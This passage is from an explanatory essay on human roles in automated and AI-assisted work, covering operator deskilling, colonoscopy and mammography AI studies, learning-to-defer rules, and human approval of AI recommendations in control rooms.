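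A cruise ship accident shows how a handover between people can add to the problem. The captain and the staff captain had entered the wrong sea conditions into the automatic navigation system. When alarms sounded, they raised the limit on how sharply the system could steer, which made the ship's turns worse. They then handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge. The mate, who didn't know about the settings, took manual control as the turns grew, but each correction made the next swing larger. The ship leaned to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Bainbridge had predicted that an out-of-practice operator who took over might set a process swinging like this, but the mate also lacked information that even a well-practised officer would have needed.

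Accidents like these show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it operates, because people rarely write long reports about takeovers that go well.

Designers can avoid the problem in some processes. If a plant can stop safely and cheaply, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown, so that nobody has to understand the situation within seconds. This isn't possible for an aircraft in flight. Where failures develop within seconds, she says the response has to be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if a reliable automatic response is impossible and failure would be unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, operators can learn a few responses so thoroughly that they can perform them before working out the cause, which gives them time to diagnose the fault. She also wants automation to fail obviously and to report unusual changes that it is correcting. Such reports would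 have helped the crew of the 747SP, who needed to know how much the autopilot was correcting.

### Keeping skills that the machine now exercises

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge says that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the judgment of how much to adjust and when. Knowledge fades too, and people who learned it only in a classroom may never have understood it properly. The automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, who now worked as monitors, and she worried that their successors would have no chance to acquire those skills.

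In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested the claim about fading skills by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

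The study supports Bainbridge's claims about knowledge and thinking much more than her claims about manual control. The sample of sixteen pilots was small, and all of them had learned to fly by hand, so the study provides little evidence about people who start with automation. A designer who worries only about whether operators can still work the controls may overlook a decline in their knowledge and thinking.

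Good results with automation can also conceal that a person never had the skill. Strauch describes a captain who crashed on the approach to Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. The captain had failed two flight examinations, struggling with instrument approaches in both, before passing each on the second attempt. A colleague said that the captain usually let the autopilot fly those approaches, which left only the speed to control by hand. For at least 90 days before the crash, the captain had flown only in good visibility. On the night of the crash, in light snow, the captain let the speed fall too low.

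Periodic manual work is the most direct remedy. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. This maintains their skill and knowledge, and for a while it also gives them an up-to-date picture of the process. However, the machine might have done the work better during that time, and managers may not accept this. The airline in the San Francisco accident told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying.

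Operators may value practice at manual control more than their managers do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought people want to know they could take over if they had to. For operators without that confidence, she considered the job one of the worst kinds, very boring but with a lot of responsibility.

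Simulators let people practise responding to dangerous events without causing them. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Neither kind can simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so she recommends training operators in general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. The pipeline operators had trained on simulators, but investigators found that the sessions had become routine and hadn't prepared them for the rupture.

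Simulators also cost money, and Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automation may need the most training, because its operators get so little experience on the job. Anyone who defends the Leftover Principle by pointing to savings on wages should subtract this cost. The training also has to be repeated, since the skills will fade again.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medicine offers a newer test of whether automation weakens people's skills. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the doctor looks. A standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

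Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied records from four Polish centers that introduced an AI system in late 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the later examinations.

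This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which gave the centers room for more patients from the waiting list. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients were also slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, but the study adjusted for age using only those two groups. The largest drop was at the center with the highest starting rate, and part of that drop could be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

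Two further results don't fit easily with the explanation that the doctors simply lost skill. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. The difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if the patients or the workload had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. If the doctors did become less observant, they don't seem to have missed more of the most worrying growths, although these were rare enough that a difference could have gone undetected.

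Later studies haven't found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 examinations over three years, matched so that patients examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors' detection rate without AI did not decline. Those who had started with a rate of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from one hospital and that the research team included developers of the AI. Doctors could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some deskilling.

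Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran the other study, a trial in Norway described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, a less established measure than the adenoma detection rate.

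| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than at the start. The AI had helped only the less experienced doctors. Some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group.

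Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in the Polish study may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This is plausible, and it would matter in practice, because an AI system that breaks down leaves its users in the same position as the Polish doctors. But the Japanese doctors were also working where AI was still in use, and their unaided detection did not decline. The disagreement remains open. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, also signed the Polish team's reply to its critics, which describes the original work as a way to generate hypotheses and calls for rigorous trials.

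In one of the letters that prompted the reply, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish finding as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of results with and without it.

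Separate records are useful, since nobody would have seen the Polish drop without them. The case for practice with the AI off is less clear. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If their drop was real, that much practice did not prevent it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and more practice might not fix that.

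The colonoscopy evidence is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't show how large or lasting the effects are. The studies are also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still held the camera and searched every bowel themselves, with or without the AI. Applying the Leftover Principle strictly would mean giving the search to the machine as soon as it was good enough, and doctors would then lose far more practice than any of these studies examined. The studies also don't cover doctors who learn with AI from their first day.

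### When better automation is the answer

An engineer might reply that all these remedies treat a symptom, and that the solution is to make automation reliable enough that people never have to take over. That would solve the problem at every step of the argument and provide the guarantee that Hollnagel and Woods wanted, but Strauch considers such a guarantee impossible for now. Imperfect automation can still make a system safer, even if it makes the human role worse.

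In an invented example, a machine fails ten times a year and its operator catches 80% of the failures, so two get through. Engineers improve the machine until it fails five times a year, but the operator now has less practice and trusts the machine more, and catches only half. On average 2.5 failures get through, more than before the improvement. If the engineers improve the machine until it fails once a year, the operator may catch only 20% of failures, but the average that get through drops to 0.8. Improving the machine reduces the failures that get through only if the number of failures falls by a larger factor than the operator's miss rate rises.

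Aviation seems to have done well by this calculation. When Bainbridge wrote, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. Strauch, writing in 2017, reported only one fatal commercial jet accident there since 2009, in San Francisco. He credits more reliable equipment along with better procedures, oversight and training, so the improvement isn't all due to automation. Still, Bainbridge can be right about the operator's job even if the system as a whole becomes safer. Anyone judging a division of work needs both numbers, and a supplier will usually have only the machine's failure rate.

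### Questions for an assessor

Hollnagel and Dekker, two of the main critics of function allocation, extend Bainbridge's idea from automation to training, procedures and design in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They argue that specialists in these areas treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove, although systems function only because people adapt. They distinguish work as designers imagine it from work as people do it. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams went through an elaborate set-up before each operation to make a new monitoring system show what they needed, and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

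Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and offer no new measurements, so they don't change the evidence on vigilance or skill. They suggest asking workers what gets in their way, and "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do?" This advice is still sound, because an assessor who reads only the job description will miss tasks like that set-up. Workers can answer these questions better than they can judge their own vigilance, which an assessor has to test.

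The table combines both approaches. The assessor should decide beforehand what counts as a pass, as the railway's planners did for the software but not for the controller.

| Question about the remaining role | Observable sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Can the person notice a failure late in a quiet shift, with their other work going on? | They miss test faults, or notice them later as the shift goes on |
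| Will the machine make its own trouble visible? | Records show it correcting a growing fault long before anyone knew |
| Can people tell what an alarm means? | They silence alarms routinely, or keep to a first diagnosis when new readings contradict it |
| Does the person know what the process is doing now? | With the screens covered, they can't describe its state or what will happen next |
| Is there enough time to understand the problem and act? | In exercises, the deadline passes before they have a diagnosis, or they act without one |
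| Can the person still do the work without the machine? | Their unaided results have fallen below the required standard, or nobody has recorded any |
| Can new staff learn the job? | Only people who did the work before automation can handle the exercises |
| Can the person recognize a bad decision by the machine? | They accept planted errors about as often as correct outputs |
| Does the job description match the work? | Staff rely on workarounds that the designers have never heard of |
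| What happens if the person doesn't respond? | The process carries on towards harm because it has no safe way to stop |

Faults staged to test operators belong in a simulator or a clearly separate test mode. Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting the real automation if they see it fail more often because of deliberate faults.

The original railway desk would probably fail several of these tests. Its controller has no part in ordering the trains, so probably couldn't describe the traffic if the screens were covered. A serious accident happens about once in five years, and if five controllers share the desk, each can expect to handle one every 25 years. Hardly any of them could learn to handle an accident from experience, so the railway would have to pay for regular exercises. It could also install a system that stops every train when the controller doesn't respond. That would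 prevent further collisions, but somebody would still have to get the passengers off the stranded trains.

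## Choosing which cases an AI system decides and which it passes to people

The railway planners gave each function entirely to the software or entirely to the controller. When a function consists of many separate cases, such as scans to read or alarms to diagnose, designers can instead have the AI system decide some cases and pass the others to a person. Researchers call this deferral.

Deferral resembles the Leftover Principle applied to cases instead of functions, because the machine takes every case it can decide and people get the rest. This comparison is an interpretation, since researchers who study deferral don't seem to use the principle's name. How well it holds depends on the rule the system uses to choose cases, and it fits some methods badly because they also consider how well a person would do.

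### Rules for passing on a case

Research on such rules began with Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that is allowed to reject a case instead of answering. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection always costs *c*. If the system gives its best answer a probability *p* of being right, its expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*. It should therefore reject the case when

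> 1 − *p* > *c*

With *c* at 0.1, the system answers when it is at least 90% confident and rejects everything else.

Chow also showed that a designer can calculate the error rate from the rejections. Suppose the designer raises *c* from 0.10 to 0.11, and the system then answers 20 more cases. Each has a chance of error between 10% and 11%, so about two will be wrong. The designer can add up many small steps like this to get the total number of errors without checking the answers.

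All this assumes that the probabilities are accurate, but a model that reports 90% confidence may be right only 80% of the time. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different types of answer.

Chow's rule also gives every rejected case the same cost, whoever has to deal with it next. People find some cases much harder than others, and a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that they may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases where it is unsure. *Predict Responsibly* proposed "learning to defer" in 2018 as an extension of Chow's approach that takes the next decision-maker into account. The system then passes on a case when

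> the AI's expected loss on the case > the person's expected loss on the case + the cost of passing it on

The last term covers things like the person's time and the delay. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, without this term, a system makes the fewest errors by giving each case to whoever is more likely to get it right. If the right-hand side is the same for every case, the fuller rule becomes Chow's rule.

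Each of the two rules can pass on scans that the other would leave to the AI system. In this invented example, radiologists make errors on 5% of scans on average, and passing a scan to a radiologist counts as 0.02 errors. Chow's rule uses their sum, 0.07, as the threshold for every scan.

| Scan | AI's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Chow's rule | Fuller rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
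| Clear image | 1% | 2% | AI decides | AI decides |
| Unusual angle | 20% | 5% | Pass on | Pass on |
| Badly blurred image | 30% | 35% | Pass on | AI decides |
| Patient's history explains a shadow | 6% | 1% | AI decides | Pass on |

Chow's rule passes the blurred image to the radiologist because the AI is unsure of it, even though the radiologist would do worse than the AI. A system that uses AI confidence alone therefore follows the purer leftover rule. The fuller rule is closer to applying the comparison rule, with cost added, to one case at a time.

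### Training a system to defer

To use the fuller rule, a system has to estimate how likely the person is to be right on a case the person hasn't seen yet. Mozannar and Sontag train it on past cases for which they have both the right answer and an expert's answer. They add one more output, "pass it on", to the model's list of possible answers. The model gives each output a share, and the shares add up to 1. For each past case, the training program adjusts the model to raise the share of the right answer. If the expert was right, it also raises the share of "pass it on". In symbols, the program minimizes

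> −log(share of the right answer) − *e* × log(share of "pass it on")

where *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not.

For example, suppose a certain kind of alarm in the power station's control room comes from a pump in 70% of cases and from a valve in 30%, and operators diagnose 80% of these alarms correctly. With perfect training, the shares are these three numbers divided by 1.8 (1 plus the operators' 0.8). That gives 0.39 for the pump, 0.17 for the valve and 0.44 for "pass it on", which is the largest share, so the operator gets the alarm. If operators were right only 60% of the time, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the software would answer "pump". With perfect training, the software always passes on an alarm when the operator is more likely to be right than the software, and answers when the reverse is true.

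A simpler method is to train the AI by itself, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two models' confidence. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which this fails because the AI is too simple to learn everything. The cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. An AI trained by itself has to fit both groups and probably fits neither. Training the AI together with the rule for passing on cases lets the AI leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. This is almost the reverse of the Leftover Principle, since the machine specializes in the cases that people would get wrong.

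Learning to defer depends on records of what people decided, and these become scarce once the system is running. People then decide only the cases it passes to them, so nobody learns how well they would now do on the others. *Human-AI Collaborative Decision-Making* (2022) criticizes the method for offering no way to learn from such partial, non-random data, which a system must do to keep up with changing conditions. Researchers have since worked on parts of the problem. The studies cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) include methods for handling experts who vary, missing records of experts' decisions, workload limits and conditions that change over time.

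Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) note in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that methods of this kind also treat the way people decide as unaffected by the system. If people lose skill because they see fewer cases, an estimate made before the system was introduced will be too favorable.

### A thousand cases

An invented example shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Staff at a hospital decide 1,000 cases without AI and make 50 errors, an average of 5%. The hospital then installs an AI system that decides 800 of the cases, with 8 errors, and passes the other 200 to staff. A planner who applies the 5% average to those 200 cases expects 10 more errors, for a total of 18.

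But the AI passed on the hard cases, and people err on 15% of them. They make 30 errors, so the total is 38.

| Arrangement | Errors on the 800 easier cases | Errors on the 200 hard cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Deferral, as the planner expected | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Deferral, with the true error rate | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Deferral, if people now err on 21% of hard cases | 8 | 42 | 50 |

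The system still makes fewer errors than people alone, but only 12 fewer instead of 32. People do as well on the hard cases as they did before, so the whole improvement comes from the easier cases, where the AI makes 8 errors and people made 20.

This improvement disappears if people get worse at the hard cases, which could happen because they have lost four-fifths of their practice. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether AI erodes skill, but the margin is not large. If people's error rate on the hard cases reaches 21%, the total is back to 50, and above that rate the hospital would have done better without the AI.

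The hospital could easily miss such a decline. The staff's error rate rises from 5% to 15% as soon as the system starts, because they no longer see the easy cases. A manager might wrongly conclude that they have lost skill, or might blame the harder cases for a real loss of skill. To tell the difference, the hospital needs to know the staff's error rate on the hard cases before the system started. It can measure this by having people decide every case at first while the AI only records which ones it would have passed on. Even then, a decline may take time to detect, because with 200 cases at a 15% error rate, chance alone will often move the count by five errors either way.

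It might also have been better not to pass the 200 cases to people. If the AI would have erred on 12% of them, it would have made 24 errors, and full automation would have led to 32 errors in total instead of 38. A designer can't discover this from the AI's confidence alone, because it also depends on people's 15% error rate.

The example leaves out one advantage of deferral. People now have 200 cases instead of 1,000, so if the hospital keeps the same staff, they can give each hard case five times as much attention. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) build this into the design by choosing which cases the algorithm decides alone, then dividing a fixed budget of human effort among the others to minimize the total error.

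They tested the idea on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs, and an algorithm that judged all of them made errors on 4%. The best division of the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. A designer who applied the Leftover Principle to the whole function would have given every photograph to the algorithm, since it was better than the doctors on average, and the error rate would have stayed at 4%.

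The improvement had two causes. The algorithm's errors were concentrated in a small set of photographs, and it made none on about 40% of all the photographs. The researchers could also assign several doctors to each remaining photograph, a benefit that an employer who uses deferral to cut staff would lose. They calculated the results from judgments doctors had already made independently, so nobody had worked under the new arrangement.

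### How people do when AI chooses their cases

Two groups of researchers have tested deferral with people who classified ordinary images, such as animals and vehicles. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) used 100 images and an AI that classified 77% of them correctly. The AI passed an image to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is Chow's rule with the average human error rate as the penalty for passing an image on.

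| Who decided | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, who could pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could pass images to people | 87.0% |

The purer leftover rule did very well here. Only three of the 146 person-AI pairs did worse than the AI alone. If every image had gone to whichever of the two would get it right, accuracy would have been 89.9%, so a better rule could have added less than three percentage points. The AI and the people evidently made different mistakes, which a designer can't count on in other settings.

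People were much worse at choosing what to pass to the AI. Among the harder images, how often they passed one on was unrelated to its difficulty. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues taught people a rule like the AI's, and people followed it, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. The researchers concluded that people can't judge their own abilities well enough. Still, people's confidence partly tracked their accuracy. They were right about 43% of the images they felt least sure of and 87% of those they felt surest of.

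People may also judge an AI's ability at one task by its work on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) had 611 people make two kinds of prediction. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder kind, people passed it fewer of the easier predictions, even though it still made those as well as anyone could. These results favor letting the AI choose the cases, at least where its confidence is reliable.

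However, the people in the experiment by Fügener and colleagues didn't know that an AI was choosing anything. They classified all 100 images, and the researchers worked out afterwards which ones the AI would have passed on. In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) divided 196 people into three groups and had each person classify 20 distorted images. Two groups got images that an AI had actually selected for them, but only one of those groups knew this. The third group got images at random.

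| Group | Images classified correctly | Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | Confidence in own ability, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chose the images, and people knew | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| AI chose the images, and people didn't know | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |
| Random images | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |

The AI would have correctly classified only 60% of the images it passed to people. Together, the AI and the people classified 80.0% of images correctly, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. These figures imply that the AI passed on about one image in six. Knowing about the AI made no significant difference, so people probably liked the images themselves. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to people's greater confidence in their own ability.

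This result is encouraging, but it supports the fuller rule, not the leftover rule. The AI passed on an image only when a second model, which predicted whether people would classify the image correctly, was more confident than the AI's own classifier. People therefore got images that suited them. In the thousand-case example, they got the cases that were hard for everyone, and someone who is wrong three times as often as before may well enjoy the work less.

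Later data suggest that people are also less accurate on images the AI is unsure of, but that their accuracy falls less than the AI's. The supplement to *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, gives a formula for one person's accuracy: 0.44 plus 0.31 times the AI's expected accuracy on the image. When the AI's expected accuracy is 90%, one person is right about 72% of the time. When it is 30%, one person is right about 53% of the time, and a group of five about 71%. By this formula, one person and the AI are equally accurate when the AI's expected accuracy is about 64%. Below that, passing the image to one person should help.

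None of these experiments lasted long enough to test the effects of lost practice. Hemmer and colleagues paid people for about ten minutes' work on a task that needs no training, which is very different from working as a radiologist who sees only difficult scans for five years.

### When automation beats assistance

Deferral leaves each case to either the AI or a person. A designer can also have a person decide with the AI's advice. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) model when each arrangement is best in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*. In their model, the best arrangement depends on how accurate the person and the AI are, how often good advice corrects a person who would have been wrong, and how often bad advice misleads one who would have been right.

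In an invented case, a person working alone is right 80% of the time. Good advice corrects 70% of the person's errors, and bad advice spoils 40% of the person's right answers. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the person's accuracy with advice is

> 0.85 × (0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) + 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.871

The best arrangement changes as the AI improves:

| AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI advice | Best arrangement |
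|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 75.6% | Person alone |
| 85% | 80% | 87.1% | Person with advice |
| 95% | 80% | 91.7% | AI alone |

In the last row, the person still rejects some good advice and makes the AI's decisions worse on balance. With these figures, automation becomes the better choice once the AI's accuracy reaches about 89%. The calculation assumes that the person and the AI err independently on a given case, which may not be true if the same blurred image misleads both.

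The accuracies differ from case to case, so one system may need all three arrangements. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta tested this in a simulation with data from an experiment in which people had classified 100 images. They limited human effort to what one person would need to classify every image. The AI decided the 64 easiest images alone, and one person with AI advice decided each of the next 16. The remaining effort allowed about four people, without advice, to classify each of the 20 hardest. Accuracy was 19.5 percentage points higher than with one person per image and no AI. Over the same baseline, full automation gained 8.9 points, and giving people advice on every image gained 11.7.

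According to the supplement, almost all of the improvement came from replacing people with the AI where it did better. Moving the freed people to the hard images added three points, and advice contributed nothing. Deferral, with the freed people reassigned to hard images, would have captured nearly all of the benefit on these images, although advice helped more with other data.

Amin and colleagues explain one way in which advice can do harm. A doctor sees a test result that suggests a disease. The AI has used the same result and also suggests the disease, and the doctor takes this as independent confirmation. The doctor has now counted one piece of evidence twice. In their model, the effect of advice depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

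- With little overlap, advice helps until the AI becomes good enough to work alone.
- With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person worse, so it is better to withhold it until the AI improves.
- With high overlap, advice is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the AI can take over.

In all three situations, automation eventually gives the best decisions if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This result doesn't by itself support the Leftover Principle, because the model compares only the quality of decisions. It takes the person's own knowledge as given and doesn't account for what job that person has left.

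Assistance may combine what a person and an AI know into a decision more accurate than either would have made alone, which deferral can't do. For example, an AI might estimate a house's price from its records, and a person might adjust the estimate after seeing a photograph. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, distinguish this benefit from that of using the better of two separate decisions on each case, which deferral can provide. The same paper reports that in the vast majority of studies, people with AI advice still did worse than the AI alone, so designers shouldn't assume that combining knowledge will improve decisions.

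### Breast screening and chest X-rays

A large medical trial tested a design in which AI decides how much human attention a case gets but never decides the case alone. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination and used the score to assign it to one radiologist or two. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

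| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. Cancers found between screenings matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the result for these cancers as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI is not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did. The 16% lower rate of invasive cancers between screenings in Hall (2026), *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, calls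 for the same caution, since it is based on 75 cases against 89.

An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Without AI, 1,000 examinations need 2,000 readings. If all readings count equally, a 44% cut leaves 1,120, so about 880 examinations went to one radiologist and 120 to two. Another early analysis found that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with no increase in false alarms.

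The trial can't show how much of this came from choosing the number of readers and how much from the help with detection, because the AI group had both. It also doesn't show that the software could have safely cleared any of the women by itself, because at least one radiologist read every examination. The radiologists therefore kept seeing easy cases as well as hard ones, even if they saw fewer in total.

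Some systems for chest X-rays go further and report normal images without a radiologist. The software estimates the chance that an X-ray shows anything abnormal. If the chance is below a very low threshold, it issues a normal report. Otherwise, the X-ray goes to a radiologist. This is much closer to the Leftover Principle. Designers can defend this approach with the finding by Raghu and colleagues that an algorithm may make no errors on a large set of easy cases. It is hard to show that a particular set is that safe and stays that safe once hospitals use different equipment or treat different patients.

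The two designs differ most when the software is wrong about an easy case. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist still had a chance to see the cancer. With autonomous reporting, nobody looks at the image, so the hospital may learn of the mistake only when the patient comes back ill.

A hospital can have radiologists check a random sample of the automated reports for mistakes. These checks would also give them some practice on normal images and provide the missing records of how well people do on cases the AI now decides. But a small sample will probably miss most rare errors. Suppose the software reports 3,000 X-rays a year and misses something important in three of them. Radiologists who recheck 5% of the reports would read 150 X-rays a year and find, on average, one of these mistakes about every seven years. To find one a year, they would have to recheck 1,000 X-rays, a third of the work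 the software was supposed to save.

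## Having people check AI recommendations and answer for them

When a hospital lets software report normal X-rays, nobody looks at most of those images. Many organisations prefer to have a person approve every output. The AI system recommends an action, and nothing happens until somebody accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation.

This arrangement can follow directly from the Leftover Principle. Once software can work out what to do, designers give it that function and leave people to answer for the result, because software can't. The railway planners did this when they made the controller answer for the software's decisions. Requiring approval looks like an improvement, because the controller at least sees each decision first.

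How much human approval helps depends on what the controller does before giving it. Controllers in the example need four minutes to decide the order of trains themselves, or 160 minutes for the 40 decisions in a shift. If they approve each recommendation in 15 seconds, the total drops to 10 minutes. But nobody can repeat four minutes of reasoning in 15 seconds, so most of the time saved comes from skipping the check. A controller who checked everything thoroughly might need nearly the full 160 minutes, so approval saves time safely only where checking an answer is much quicker than finding one.

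### Power grids, railways and air traffic

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and AI might work together in three kinds of control room. Companies that run these networks helped develop the scenarios. People still make most of the decisions in these control rooms themselves. Grid engineers look for solutions by hand and test them in simulations, and air traffic supervisors have no integrated tool to help them divide the airspace.

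| Setting | What the AI might recommend | What the person has to judge | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Rerouting power, changing what power stations produce or using batteries | Whether this relieves an overloaded line without overloading others, even if another part of the grid fails | Until it is too late for the action to work |
| Railway | Changing a train's speed, route or platform | How the change will affect other trains, including later in the day | Minutes in an emergency, sometimes a few hours |
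| Air traffic | Splitting or merging sectors of airspace | Whether the controllers on duty can handle the traffic, given the weather and any closures | Minutes, or up to two hours for events they expect |

Grid operators can check some recommendations quickly by simulating the recommended action to see whether it relieves an overloaded line. But they have to finish by what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. For example, if the line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the operator has eight minutes to decide. An operator who spends seven minutes checking the recommendation and then rejects it has one minute left to find an alternative, which is a strong incentive to accept it.

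In air traffic control, one option is "management by consent", in which the AI acts only after a supervisor approves. With more automation, the AI changes the airspace sectors itself, and the supervisor can only revise the result afterwards.

In the railway scenario, the signalling is independent of the system that reschedules trains, so a bad rescheduling decision causes delays but can't create a dangerous situation, whoever makes it. This safeguard makes the controller's approval less critical. A grid operator who approves a bad recommendation during an emergency, by contrast, could help cause a widespread blackout.

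### Four problems with the approval role

In *Mensch und KI* ("Human and AI"), a white paper from the Swiss university FHNW, Wäfler, Eisenegger and colleagues call a job like this a leftover role. They accept that if an AI system always decided correctly, there would be no need to keep people involved for the sake of better decisions. But people who still have to monitor the AI, check its decisions or take responsibility for them are left with functions that engineers failed to automate, and Wäfler and colleagues expect this to cause four problems.

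The AI decides faster than the checker and uses more information. A grid operator may be able to confirm that a recommended action works, but will find it much harder to tell whether a better one existed or whether the forecast behind it was wrong. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, write that evaluating suggestions one can no longer understand, and taking responsibility for them, is an "impossible task", and that the problem can remain even when the AI provides explanations. Some outputs are much easier to check than others. A railway controller can verify a list of trains whose routes cross a blocked section in the next hour, but checking "the best rerouting strategy" would mean working through all the actions and trade-offs it combines.

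People who check AI recommendations lose their own skills, as Bainbridge argued, or never develop them. Approving recommendations may be particularly bad for learners, because they see the machine's answer before they have tried to produce one.

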